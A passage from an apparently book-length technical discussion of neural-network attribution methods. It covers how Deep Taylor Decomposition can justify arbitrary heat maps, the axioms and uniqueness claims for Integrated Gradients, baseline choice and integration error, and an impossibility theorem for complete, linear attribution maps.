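The derivation can fail, as it does for the network from the second worked example on gradient × input, with $h_1 = \max(0,\ 2x_1 - 0.5x_2)$, $h_2 = \max(0,\ -x_1 + x_2)$ and $f = 3h_1 - h_2$. For the input (1, 2), both hidden neurons equal 1 and the logit is 2. The positive rule assigns the whole 2 to the first hidden neuron and then to the first pixel, so its map is (2, 0). The corresponding root of the first hidden neuron is (0.5, 2). The second hidden neuron is 1.5 there, which makes the logit −1.5, so the point is not a root of the logit that the map is supposed to explain.

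### Constant roots lead back to the gradient

Sixt and Landgraf first consider roots that stay the same when the input changes slightly. If all roots are locally constant and lie in the required linear regions, and if the neurons of a layer share a root, the scores are

$$R(x) = \nabla f(x) \odot (x - \tilde x) ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\tilde x$ is the root at the pixels. The roots in higher layers disappear because each step differentiates the relevance of the layer above, and the derivative of a constant is zero. With $\tilde x = 0$, the map is gradient × input, which extends the equivalence already known for the z-rule. This conflicts with the purpose of the method, since Montavon and colleagues wanted to avoid the problems of expanding the whole network at once.

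In their abstract, Sixt and Landgraf describe the method as equivalent to gradient × input under these conditions, but the equivalence is exact only for a root at zero. Other constant roots can give any pattern for a single image. In the small network, the gradient is (7, −2.5), so the root (1, 2.04) gives the map (0, 0.1) for the image (1, 2). After software rescales the map, all the importance lies on the second pixel. But the same root gives (0.7, 0.1) for the image (1.1, 2), so the pattern changes with the image.

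### Choosing the heat map first

This limit no longer applies if the roots can vary with the input. Suppose we want the map to assign the whole logit to the second pixel, which receives nothing under the positive rule.

In the hidden layer, we choose the root $(h_2/3,\ h_2)$, where the logit is zero. The expansion gives the first hidden neuron a relevance of $3(h_1 - h_2/3) = 3h_1 - h_2$, which is the whole logit, and the second neuron gets none. In terms of the pixels, this relevance is $7x_1 - 2.5x_2$. At the pixels, we choose the root $(x_1,\ 2.8x_1)$, where this expression is also zero. For the image (1, 2), the root is (1, 2.8), and the scores are $7\cdot(1-1) = 0$ and $-2.5\cdot(2-2.8) = 2$.

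We can get other maps by changing only the root at the pixels:

| Map chosen in advance | Root at the pixels | Hidden neurons at that root | Logit at that root |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (0.71, 2) | 0.43 and 1.29 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (0.86, 2.4) | 0.51 and 1.54 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | (1, 2.8) | 0.60 and 1.80 | 0 |

All these roots are non-negative. Both hidden neurons stay active, so the expansion is exact. The maps are complete and contain no negative scores. The derivation of (0, 2) therefore meets every condition in the framework, including the condition that the logit is zero at the root, which the positive rule's own root fails. The derivation also works for every image in this linear region with a positive logit, and it always assigns the entire score to the second pixel.

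Sixt and Landgraf's general formula shows another source of freedom, the rate at which a root moves when the input changes. Replace the hidden root by

$$\Big(\frac{7h_1 - 4h_2}{9},\ h_2\Big) .$$

For the image (1, 2), this is the point (1/3, 1), as before, and the hidden relevances are again 2 and 0. But as a function of the pixels, the first neuron's relevance is now $x_2$ instead of $7x_1 - 2.5x_2$. If we take the origin as the root at the pixels, the new choice gives the map (0, 2), while the old one gives (7, −5). Both derivations use the same root points for this image in every layer, so listing the root points would not explain why the maps differ.

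Sixt and Landgraf infer from the formula that the theory can justify any explanation, though they don't prove this as a separate theorem. The claim has exceptions. For example, a pixel that feeds no active neuron always scores zero. Their proof also drops all second derivatives on the grounds that a ReLU network is piecewise linear, but this step also requires the roots to vary linearly with the activations, and the positive rule's roots generally do not. The inference still holds because the linear roots in the examples above already provide the freedom it needs.

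Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function would remove the linear regions and allow roots anywhere, but the expansions would then need higher-order terms. Sixt and Landgraf show that each layer adds another order of derivative, and they say it is unclear how these long chains would behave.

### Measuring where the roots lie

Sixt and Landgraf tested whether the roots used in practice lie in the same linear region as the input. Their network had three layers of ReLUs with ten neurons each, ten inputs, random weights and no positive biases. They drew 1,000 random inputs with an output above 0.1, calculated the roots explicitly and compared the network's gradient at each root with its gradient at the input. Two points in the same region must have equal gradients, but so can points in different regions, so the test can only overestimate the share of valid roots.

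None of the four rules they tested reached 100 per cent. The γ-rule, one of the four, lies between the z-rule and the positive rule and gives extra weight to positive contributions. With γ = 1, only 38.70 per cent of its roots had the same gradient as the input. At 13.85 per cent of the roots, the network's output was exactly the same as at the input, so there was no change to explain.

Sixt and Landgraf left the network untrained because they only needed one counterexample to disprove a general claim. They expect larger networks to do worse, since the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth. Exponential growth is a worst case, though, and the percentages may not carry over to trained image classifiers.

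The pseudocode sets the distance to a root by the neuron's relevance, while the formula in the text uses its activation. If a neuron has activation 3 and relevance 6, the pseudocode moves twice as far as the formula and goes past the point where the neuron switches off. If the experiment followed the pseudocode, some of the measured points were not the roots of the original derivation. The example with the logit of −1.5 does not depend on this difference.

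Sixt and Landgraf also state that splitting the expansion across layers cannot enlarge the region in which a root may lie, but their proof assumes the roots are fixed. Roots that vary can enlarge the region, for example by giving no relevance to a neuron that would otherwise change the gradient when it switched on or off.

### The derivation as a guide to useful rules

Proponents can defend the framework as a way to find rules that experiments then test. It led Montavon and colleagues to the rule based on the pixel range, which LRP did not have before. They tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits, with a network trained to detect whether a digit from 0 to 3 was present. In the 12 examples shown, most of the relevance fell on the correct digit. On photographs, the maps marked a shark's fin and a cat's head. Montavon and colleagues judged by eye where the relevance fell and did not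 report whether the maps changed for another class. For the photographs, they also departed from the derivation by allowing positive biases and skipping normalisation layers.

Later advice relies even more on judgement. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2019 overview by Montavon, Samek, Müller and others that recommends using different rules for different layers, inspecting the layers, and asking people which kind of explanation they find most understandable. This is a reasonable way to choose a display, but an understandable heat map can still misrepresent the network.

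Others make a stronger claim for the theory. A 2022 survey that Samek co-wrote, also quoted by Sixt and Landgraf, credits LRP with a "theoretical underpinning making it a trustworthy and robust explanation method". Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, a web page from an institute where some of the method's developers work, says LRP has a theoretical justification that can be rooted in Taylor decomposition. But the derivation cannot make a map trustworthy if it can justify the opposite map equally well. It shows that the positive rule is compatible with the framework, but the map (0, 2) is compatible with it too.

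The argument must therefore rest on experiments, which can be hard to interpret. Leila Arras, Ahmed Osman and Wojciech Samek tested the positive rule on questions about pictures of simple objects, comparing the maps with outlines of the objects each question was about. The maps marked the right objects, which seemed to contradict the finding that the rule ignores later layers. Sixt and Landgraf repeated the setup with a network that answered 93.47 per cent of the questions correctly, and compared 1,000 maps. The maps showed no visible change when Sixt and Landgraf explained a wrong answer instead of the right one, but marked other objects when they changed the question.

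They trace this to the architecture, which combines the question with the image features before the later layers. The question therefore affects the activations that the positive rule uses, even though the choice of answer hardly affects the map.

A derivation with free choices supports its conclusion only to the extent that those choices are fixed independently of the conclusion. Choosing the nearest root would meet this condition, because its definition does not depend on the desired map. In the digit experiment, Montavon and colleagues applied the nearest-root criterion to the whole network, accepting the nearest point where the output fell below a tenth of its original value. The resulting maps put some relevance on the wrong digit, and the layer-by-layer method looked better. That comparison is evidence for the layer-by-layer rules, but it would be equally strong if nobody had derived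 them from a Taylor expansion.

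## A uniqueness claim: Integrated Gradients and its axioms

Deep Taylor Decomposition can justify almost any map because its user can choose the root points. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) tried to remove this kind of freedom. They listed properties, or axioms, that a good method should have and argued that only Integrated Gradients has them all. They used axioms because they could not think of an experiment that separated a method's faults from the model's faults and from the effects of unnatural images. Their argument has two gaps, which later authors closed by adding axioms.

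### The formula and its completeness

Integrated Gradients gives feature $i$ the score

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)\,dt ,$$

which is the feature's change from the baseline $x'$ times the average derivative on the straight line from $x'$ to $x$. Consider a function of one feature, $1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so gradient × input gives a score of zero. The average derivative between 0 and 2 is ½, so Integrated Gradients gives $2\cdot\tfrac12 = 1$, the whole rise.

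Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let $g(t) = f(x' + t(x-x'))$ be the output along the line. By the chain rule,

$$g'(t) = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x-x')\big) .$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $f(x) - f(x')$, and integrating the right side gives the sum of the scores.

Sundararajan and colleagues state this result for functions that are continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, but Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that these conditions are too weak. Cantor's staircase meets them and rises from 0 to 1, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so its score would be 0 when completeness requires 1. Lipschitz functions, which include ReLU networks, are those whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Lerma and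 Lucas prove completeness for Lipschitz functions that are differentiable at almost every point of the path.

The condition on the path can still fail. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the two features are equal all along the line, so the partial derivatives do not exist there. Software returns a map anyway, because it assigns the ReLU a derivative at zero, usually 0. With that value, writing the maximum as $x_2 + \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ gives the map (0, 1), while writing it as $x_1 + \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$ gives (1, 0).

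### Many paths, many complete maps

The proof of completeness works for any reasonably smooth path $\gamma$ from the baseline to the input. A path method gives feature $i$ the score

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt .$$

Take $f = x_1x_2$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The derivative with respect to each feature is the value of the other. On the straight path, both features equal $t$, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages ½, so the map is (½, ½). If we instead raise $x_1$ first, its derivative is zero throughout because $x_2$ is still zero, so its score is 0. Raising $x_2$ afterwards, with $x_1$ at 1, gives $x_2$ a score of 1, so the map is (0, 1).

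Lerma and Lucas picture the two scores for this function as areas in the unit square. The first score is the area under the path, and the second is the area above it. The areas always sum to 1, so every such path gives a complete map, and choosing a suitable path can produce any division between the two features.

### The axioms and what Sundararajan and colleagues proved

To choose among these maps, Sundararajan and colleagues use six axioms:

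| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the input and baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature's score is not zero |
| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | A feature that never affects the output scores zero |
| Implementation invariance | Networks that compute the same function have the same map |
| Completeness | The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$ |
| Linearity | The map for $af + bg$ is $a$ times the map for $f$ plus $b$ times the map for $g$ |
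| Symmetry | If swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, their scores are equal |

To illustrate implementation invariance, they compare two networks:

$$\max\big(0,\ \max(0,x_1) - 1 - \max(0,x_2)\big), \qquad \max\big(0,\ \max(0,x_1-1) - \max(0,x_2)\big).$$

The two networks give the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP and DeepLIFT give the two networks different maps. The z-rule's maps differ, at (1.5, −0.5) and (2, −1), when its denominators leave out the biases. When the denominators include them, the rule equals gradient × input and gives (3, −1) for both networks.

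Sundararajan and colleagues claim that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that the straight path is the only path that also satisfies symmetry. They prove the symmetry claim in an appendix. For the claim about path methods, they cite a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman on cost sharing in economics.

In a cost-sharing problem, $f$ is the cost of a project, each feature is one participant's demand, and each score is that participant's share of the cost. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that this is mathematically the same as using a zero baseline to explain a network. Integrated Gradients corresponds to the Aumann–Shapley method of dividing costs.

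Sundararajan and colleagues also concede that averages of several paths can satisfy all the axioms. The Shapley value, for example, averages over every order of switching the features from baseline to input. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0), because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the line, while the Shapley value gives (½, ½). They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". Their practical objection to the Shapley value is the computation it requires, since the number of orders grows factorially with the number of features.

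### Detours that satisfy four axioms

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found that Friedman's theorem does not transfer to neural networks. The theorem assumes that costs never fall when a demand rises, that the cost function has continuous derivatives, and that nobody's share is negative. Under these conditions, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of attributions along monotone paths, on which each feature moves in only one direction. But a network's logit can rise or fall as a feature increases, so its explanations need negative scores. Once negative scores are allowed, methods that use paths that double back also satisfy the three axioms.

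A counterexample uses $f = x_1x_2$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). The path runs from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0). On the first segment, $x_2$ rises while $x_1$ is 0, so $x_2$ receives no attribution. On the second, $x_1$ rises while $x_2$ is 1, so $x_1$ receives 1. On the third, $x_2$ falls while $x_1$ is 1, so $x_2$ receives −1. The resulting map is (1, −1), even though $x_2$ is 0 in both the baseline and the input. On every monotone path $x_2$ stays at 0, so the map is (0, 0), and any average over monotone paths is also (0, 0).

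Every path method, including the detour, satisfies all four axioms. For the input (1, 1), circling the unit square $n$ times before taking the diagonal gives $(0.5 + n,\ 0.5 - n)$, so ten laps give (10.5, −9.5). Lundstrom and colleagues leave open whether any methods that are not averages of paths also satisfy the four axioms.

They repair the claim with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative scores when moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the output. On the unit square, the product $x_1x_2$ never falls as either feature increases, so the axiom rules out the detour, which gives a negative score. The only methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy are again averages of monotone path methods.

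The proof reduces the new problem to Friedman's. If the derivatives of $f$ are bounded, adding a steep enough linear function makes it non-decreasing in every input. For $x_1x_2 - x_1$, adding $x_1$ is enough. Friedman's theorem applies to the sum, and linearity lets us subtract the linear function's attributions afterwards. Lundstrom and colleagues extend the result to networks with ReLUs and maxima, provided that the paths do not run along the kinks, as the diagonal path does for $\max(x_1, x_2)$.

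*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) had already repeated the claim that Integrated Gradients is the only method with the desired properties. Two papers from 2020 took further uniqueness claims from cost sharing and made the same mistake. In one of them, Sundararajan and Amir Najmi claim that any method with linearity and insensitivity to units reduces to cost sharing. For a function of one feature, the score $f(x') - f(x)$ has both properties but the wrong sign, since it is negative whenever the output rises from $x'$ to $x$.

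### Symmetry and curved paths

The claim that symmetry selects the straight path is partly right. Suppose two features both go from 0 to 1, and a monotone path leaves the diagonal at $(a, a)$ and next meets it at $(b, b)$. Let $c(z)$ be 0 below $a$, $z - a$ between $a$ and $b$, and $b - a$ above $b$. The function $c(x_1)\,c(x_2)$ is symmetric, and along the path it changes only between those two points. The two features' scores are the areas under and above the path in the square with corners $(a, a)$ and $(b, b)$. These areas are unequal because the path stays on one side of the diagonal, which violates symmetry. A path that satisfies symmetry must therefore follow the diagonal.

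(The published proofs have small errors. Sundararajan and colleagues give their test function two conflicting values in one region, and the replacement by Lerma and Lucas can jump at its upper end. The area argument avoids both problems.)

However, the axiom applies only when the two features equal each other in the baseline and also in the input. Lerma and Lucas point out that a method can take the straight path in those cases and a curved one in all others. They intended their own example to be monotone, but between (0, 0) and (1, 3) the path's first coordinate drops to about −0.56 before it rises.

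Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give an example that is always monotone when features lie between 0 and 1:

$$\gamma_i(t) = x_i' + (x_i - x_i')\,t^{(x_i - x_i')^2} .$$

One path method follows the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and the curve $(t,\ \tfrac12 t^{1/4})$ from (0, 0) to (1, ½). For $f = x_1x_2$, the curve gives the attributions (0.4, 0.1) at (1, ½), whereas Integrated Gradients gives (0.25, 0.25). Both maps are complete, and both methods satisfy symmetry.

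Lerma and Lucas call their own example artificial and would keep straight paths unless there is a justification for abandoning them. Others have abandoned them for practical reasons. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the path to the network to reduce noise, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) also replaces the straight line. An adaptive path still gives complete maps but generally loses linearity, because the path for the sum of two networks can differ from the path for either network alone.

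### Axioms that restore uniqueness

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn rule out their curved path with affine scale invariance, which requires the scores to stay the same when the units of a feature change, for instance from Fahrenheit to Celsius. If we measure $x_2$ in the example in units half as large, its value becomes 1 and the function becomes $x_1x_2/2$. The path is then straight, and the map changes from (0.4, 0.1) to (0.25, 0.25), which violates the axiom. In general, a change of units can turn any problem in which all features change into one that runs from all zeros to all ones. Symmetry requires the diagonal path there, and changing the units back turns the diagonal into another straight line.

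This theorem still covers only single monotone paths, since the Shapley value, an average over such paths, also satisfies symmetry and affine scale invariance. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use other axioms to exclude averages. One is proportionality, which requires the scores to be proportional to the features' values when the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the features. For $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients satisfies this with scores of (0.75, 2.25), but the Shapley value violates it with (0.5, 2.5).

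Under another axiom, symmetric monotonicity, if one function's derivative with respect to feature $i$ never exceeds another function's derivative with respect to feature $j$, then the score of $i$ per unit of change must not exceed that of $j$. Another theorem starts from products of powers, where credit is divided in proportion to the exponents. For $x_1^2x_2$ at (1, 1), this gives (⅔, ⅓), while the Shapley value gives (½, ½).

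| Assumptions | Methods that remain | Functions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness, linearity, dummy | All path methods, including detours, and perhaps others | Neural networks |
| The same, plus non-decreasing positivity | Averages of monotone paths | Smooth functions and ReLU networks |
| One monotone path, symmetry, affine scale invariance | Integrated Gradients | Analytic functions and ReLU networks |
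| Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | Integrated Gradients | Analytic functions and ReLU networks |
| Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | Integrated Gradients | Analytic functions; ReLU networks if non-decreasing positivity is added |
| Credit in proportion to exponents, continuity under Taylor approximation | Integrated Gradients | Analytic functions |

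(Analytic functions are those that equal their Taylor series near every point. For ReLU networks, the theorems apply only where the integral exists.)

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's work appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025. Sarpong and Commey object that every such characterisation fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The objection has some force against the theorem about single paths, but several of the other theorems start from all methods that use a baseline, and their additional axioms select the path. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves the more modest result that its axioms determine the formula for the scores once a path has been chosen, but not the path itself.

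### Are these the right axioms?

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality looks more sensible for investors sharing a return than for features of a network. They doubt that any single method is best, since no cost-sharing method can have all the desirable properties. Completeness also has a drawback, because an impossibility theorem limits what a user can learn from complete maps.

A user may want to break one of the axioms. Suppose a medical network uses a patient's blood pressure but not their salt intake. A user looking for causes might want to give salt some credit for raising the blood pressure, but the dummy axiom requires its score to be zero. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) assigns credit along causal paths between features and drops one of the standard axioms to do so.

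None of the six original axioms requires similar inputs to have similar maps. With a zero baseline, the map for $\max(x_1, x_2)$ is (1, 0) at the input (1, 0.99) but (0, 1) at (0.99, 1). Lundstrom and colleagues prove that such jumps can occur in networks with ReLUs or maxima, but not when the gradient changes gradually.

### The choice of baseline

All the theorems take the baseline as given. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one with an output near zero and no signal in it, such as a black image, or a vector of zeros for text. An output of zero does not settle the matter. For $f = x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), every baseline $(0, b)$ has an output of zero, and Integrated Gradients gives

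$$\Big(\frac{1+b}{2},\ \frac{1-b}{2}\Big).$$

The map is (½, ½) for $b = 0$, (1, 0) for $b = 1$ and (1.5, −0.5) for $b = 2$. Changing the baseline can therefore produce any complete map for this input, even though the path is always straight.

With a black baseline, black pixels always score zero, as they do with gradient × input. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a blackbird, where the bird's own black pixels would score zero. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) favours an explicit baseline in one respect, because it makes clear which question the map answers, but warns that an average state of a physical system, used as a baseline, may never occur in reality.

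*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measured the effect on 500 ImageNet samples with a ResNet-18, using a metric called DiffID. DiffID is the network's average confidence as pixels are inserted, highest-scoring first, minus its average confidence as they are deleted in the same order. Higher values are better.

| Method | All zeros | Mean colour | Blurred copy of the image |
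|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Changing the baseline from zeros to a blurred image nearly doubled the result for Integrated Gradients and moved it ahead of the guided version. This does not establish that a blurred baseline is more accurate, because the test has its own baseline, the values that replace deleted pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the choice of these values can change which method scores best. For a linear model, it proves that Integrated Gradients is among the best methods on the deletion test when zeros replace the pixels, but that replacing them with random noise favours other methods.

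Another option is to average the maps over many baselines. *FRInGe* (2026) describes Expected Gradients, which does this with baselines usually drawn from the training data. The scores then sum to the difference between the network's output for the explained image and its average output over the baselines. The user still has to choose which images to average over.

### The error of the integral

Software replaces the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the path into equal steps and average the derivatives at the end of each step. For $x_1x_2$ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), 20 steps give each feature 0.525, so the scores sum to 1.05 instead of 1. Using the derivatives at the middle of each step would give exact scores here, because the derivatives grow linearly along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the error within 5 per cent,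 though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate upper bound for the error when the derivatives are taken at the start of each step. With $g$ the function being integrated and $t_k$ the points on the path, it is

$$\tfrac12\sum_k |g'(t_k)|\,(t_{k+1}-t_k)^2 .$$

The method therefore takes smaller steps where the gradient changes quickly. The bound assumes a smooth gradient, whereas a ReLU network's gradient jumps.

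To check the result, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing the sum of the scores with the change in the output. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap between the two equals the numerical error in the sum. But errors in individual scores can cancel. For $x_1^2 - x_2^2$ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), a single step gives scores of (2, −2) instead of (1, −1). Both scores are twice their true size, but their sum is still zero, which equals the change in the output, so the comparison shows no gap.

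*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) tested convergence more directly, for a related method that divides the change in output among paths through the network. It used a black baseline, 1,012 images of one class and between 8 and 512 steps. With 8 steps, the total of the scores already differed from the change in output by less than 1 per cent. To check individual scores, it compared the highest-ranked paths at smaller numbers of steps with those at 512. At 64 steps, the overlap exceeded 0.9 for the vast majority of images.

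Other models need many more steps. For a language model, *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 points for each of 123 baselines and 2,048 for each of five others, a total of 73,216 gradient evaluations. Errors like the one for $x_1^2 - x_2^2$ would show up if the calculation were repeated with twice as many steps and the individual scores compared. In that example, one step gives both scores at twice their correct values, while two steps give (1.5, −1.5).

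## An impossibility theorem: what complete heat maps cannot tell you

A complete heat map accounts for the difference between the output at an input and the output at a baseline, which may be far away. Users often want to know what happens close to the input. Take a single feature that rises from a baseline of 0 to the value 1, and four small ReLU networks that all output 0 at the baseline:

| Network | Behaviour between 0 and 1 | Score | Slope at 1 |
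|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(0,x)$ | Rises steadily to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $4\max(0,x) - 6\max(0,x-0.5)$ | Rises to 2, then falls to 1 | 1 | −2 |
| $2\max(0,x) - 2\max(0,x-0.5)$ | Rises to 1, then stays flat | 1 | 0 |
| $2\max(0,x) - 4\max(0,x-0.5)$ | Rises to 1, then falls to 0 | 0 | −2 |

With only one feature, completeness determines the score. A user who sees a score of 1 cannot tell whether slightly increasing the feature would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. A score of 0 also does not mean that the output is insensitive to the feature.

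In 2022, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues extended this observation to every method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. The final version of their paper, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, appeared in *PNAS* in 2024.

### Turning a question into a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues argue that understanding a model is not a well-defined goal until the user names a task. One of their tasks is recourse, where a loan applicant wants to know how income affects the predicted probability of default. Another is finding spurious features, such as a watermark that an image classifier might rely on. Both tasks depend on how the output changes when feature $j$ moves within some distance $\delta$ of its current value $x_j$.

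A hypothesis test turns such a question into a choice between two statements. For the watermark, the null hypothesis is that the output is constant in the feature near the input, and the alternative is that it varies substantially. The test receives only the heat map $\Phi(f)$ and returns $q(\Phi(f))$, the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis. A simple test might always reject when the feature's score is above 0.1 and never otherwise.

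Two rates describe its quality. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, so 1 minus specificity is the rate of false alarms. Sensitivity is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false, so 1 minus sensitivity is the rate of misses. The theorem uses the worst case over all models in the class:

$$\text{Spec} = \inf_{f:\ \text{null true}} \big(1 - q(\Phi(f))\big), \qquad \text{Sens} = \inf_{f:\ \text{null false}} q(\Phi(f)) .$$

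A perfect test scores 1 on both. A biased coin that rejects with probability $p$, whatever the map, has a specificity of $1-p$ and a sensitivity of $p$. The theorem states that for every complete and linear method, and every test that uses only its map,

$$\text{Spec} \le 1 - \text{Sens} .$$

Therefore, no test can be guaranteed to do better than random guessing. If a test detects variation at least 90 per cent of the time in every model whose output varies, then for some model with a constant output it wrongly reports variation at least 90 per cent of the time.

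The method must be complete, either for a single baseline or, like Expected Gradients, for the average over a distribution of baselines. It must also satisfy a form of linearity. If the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature must get the score that its own function would get alone. Linearity and the dummy axiom from the previous section together imply this condition. The class of models must contain piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks can represent. The baseline must fall outside the neighbourhood of $x_j$ with positive probability.

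### Why any score fits any local behaviour

The proof constructs two models that have the same map but require opposite answers. Start with one feature and write $X_j$ for its baseline value, which may be random. Let $u$ be a piecewise linear function that behaves however we like within $\delta$ of $x_j$ and is constant further out. Let

$$v(t) = \max(0,\ |t - x_j| - \delta),$$

which is zero throughout the neighbourhood and positive outside it. The function $u + cv$ then behaves exactly like $u$ near the input, whatever the number $c$. By completeness, its score is

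$$u(x_j) - \mathbb E[u(X_j)] - c\,\mathbb E[v(X_j)] .$$

The baseline sometimes falls outside the neighbourhood, so $\mathbb E[v(X_j)]$ is positive and we can choose $c$ to produce any score. For example, take $x_j = 1$, $\delta = 0.5$, a baseline of 0 and $u(t) = t$ in the neighbourhood. With $c = 9$ the score is $1 - 0.5 - 4.5 = -4$, even though the output rises with the feature everywhere near the input. For a model with many features, we add up one such function per feature, and by linearity each feature gets the score of its own function.

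We can choose one model for which the null hypothesis is true and another for which it is false, and set the value of $c$ in each so that their maps are equal. The test receives the same map both times, so it rejects with the same probability $p$. The first model limits the test's specificity to at most $1-p$, and the second limits its sensitivity to at most $p$, so specificity and sensitivity sum to at most 1.

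Conversely, two models can be identical near the input and still have very different scores, because the scores also depend on how the models behave far from it.

### Experiments on trained networks

Training might rarely produce such pairs of models. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues repeatedly trained neural networks to high accuracy, computed SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores for various features of each network, and compared the scores with the network's behaviour. The recourse task was to decide whether the output was increasing or decreasing in a feature, and the spurious-feature task was to decide whether the output was flat or varying. The datasets included wine ratings for the recourse task and CIFAR-10 for the spurious-feature task.

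When Bilodeau and colleagues plotted the tests' sensitivity against their specificity, the points lay near the diagonal line where guesses made by flipping a biased coin would fall. The tests were also no more accurate than random guessing. High accuracy alone would not show that a test works, because one answer may be more common than the other. If the output rises in 80 per cent of cases, a test that always returns "rising" is right 80 per cent of the time without using the map.

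These results are stronger evidence about ordinary networks than the theorem is, because nobody designed the networks to defeat the test. But Bilodeau and colleagues published the curves without the areas under them, which are the usual summary of such a plot, so it is hard to say how large an advantage over chance a reader could have missed. The results also depend on the size of the neighbourhood the experimenter chooses and how much variation counts as substantial.

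### Evaluating the model at changed inputs

Once the user has defined the task, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend evaluating the model repeatedly instead of interpreting a map. To answer a question about income, the user changes the income and computes the prediction again. To test for a spurious feature, the user can draw $n$ random values of the feature from the neighbourhood and reject the null hypothesis if the output ever differs from the original. A constant output never triggers a rejection, so the specificity is 1.

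The sensitivity depends on how abruptly the model can change. Suppose the output changes by at most $L$ times the change in the feature. If it differs from its original value by $\varepsilon$ at some point, it must also differ over a stretch around that point, and a random query has some chance of landing there. On a poster about the paper, Bilodeau and colleagues give the sensitivity as

$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n .$$

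This is too optimistic, because the change may occur at the edge of the neighbourhood. With $L = \delta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the formula gives a single query a detection probability of 1. But a function can stay flat until the feature has risen by 0.5 and then climb to a difference of 0.5 at the upper edge. It differs from its original value on only a quarter of the neighbourhood, so a random query misses the change three times out of four. The guaranteed chance of detection per query is $\varepsilon/(2L\delta)$.

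The method still needs few queries for one feature. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, detecting a change with 95 per cent probability takes 59 random queries, whereas the published formula gives 14. A dozen evenly spaced queries that include both ends of the neighbourhood would detect it with certainty.

The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features may change together. Suppose ten features can each move by up to 1, the output changes by at most the largest of these moves, and we are looking for a change of 0.5. In the worst case, the output changes only in one corner that occupies $(1/4)^{10}$ of the neighbourhood, or about a millionth. Random search would then need about three million queries for a 95 per cent chance of success. The guarantee also depends on knowing $L$. Without such a bound, no finite number of queries can rule out a narrow spike between the points queried.

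### Completeness and the local linear model

The plain gradient describes the model close to the input, but it is not complete. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, had already shown that a single map cannot generally be both complete and purely local. Within each linear region, a ReLU network computes one function $w^\top x + b$. They say a map has weak dependence on the input if, within a connected region, it depends only on $w$ and $b$, so two images in the same region have the same map. The gradient and guided backpropagation both have this property.

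Their definition of completeness is looser than the usual one. Some fixed rule must recover the output from the map and the input together, but the scores do not have to sum to any particular value. In a second version, the rule must recover the difference between the outputs at the input and at a baseline, using the maps and values of both. The usual definition would make the result trivial. For example, if $f(x) = x$ and the baseline is zero, the score must be 1 at $x=1$ and 2 at $x=2$, although both inputs lie in the same region.

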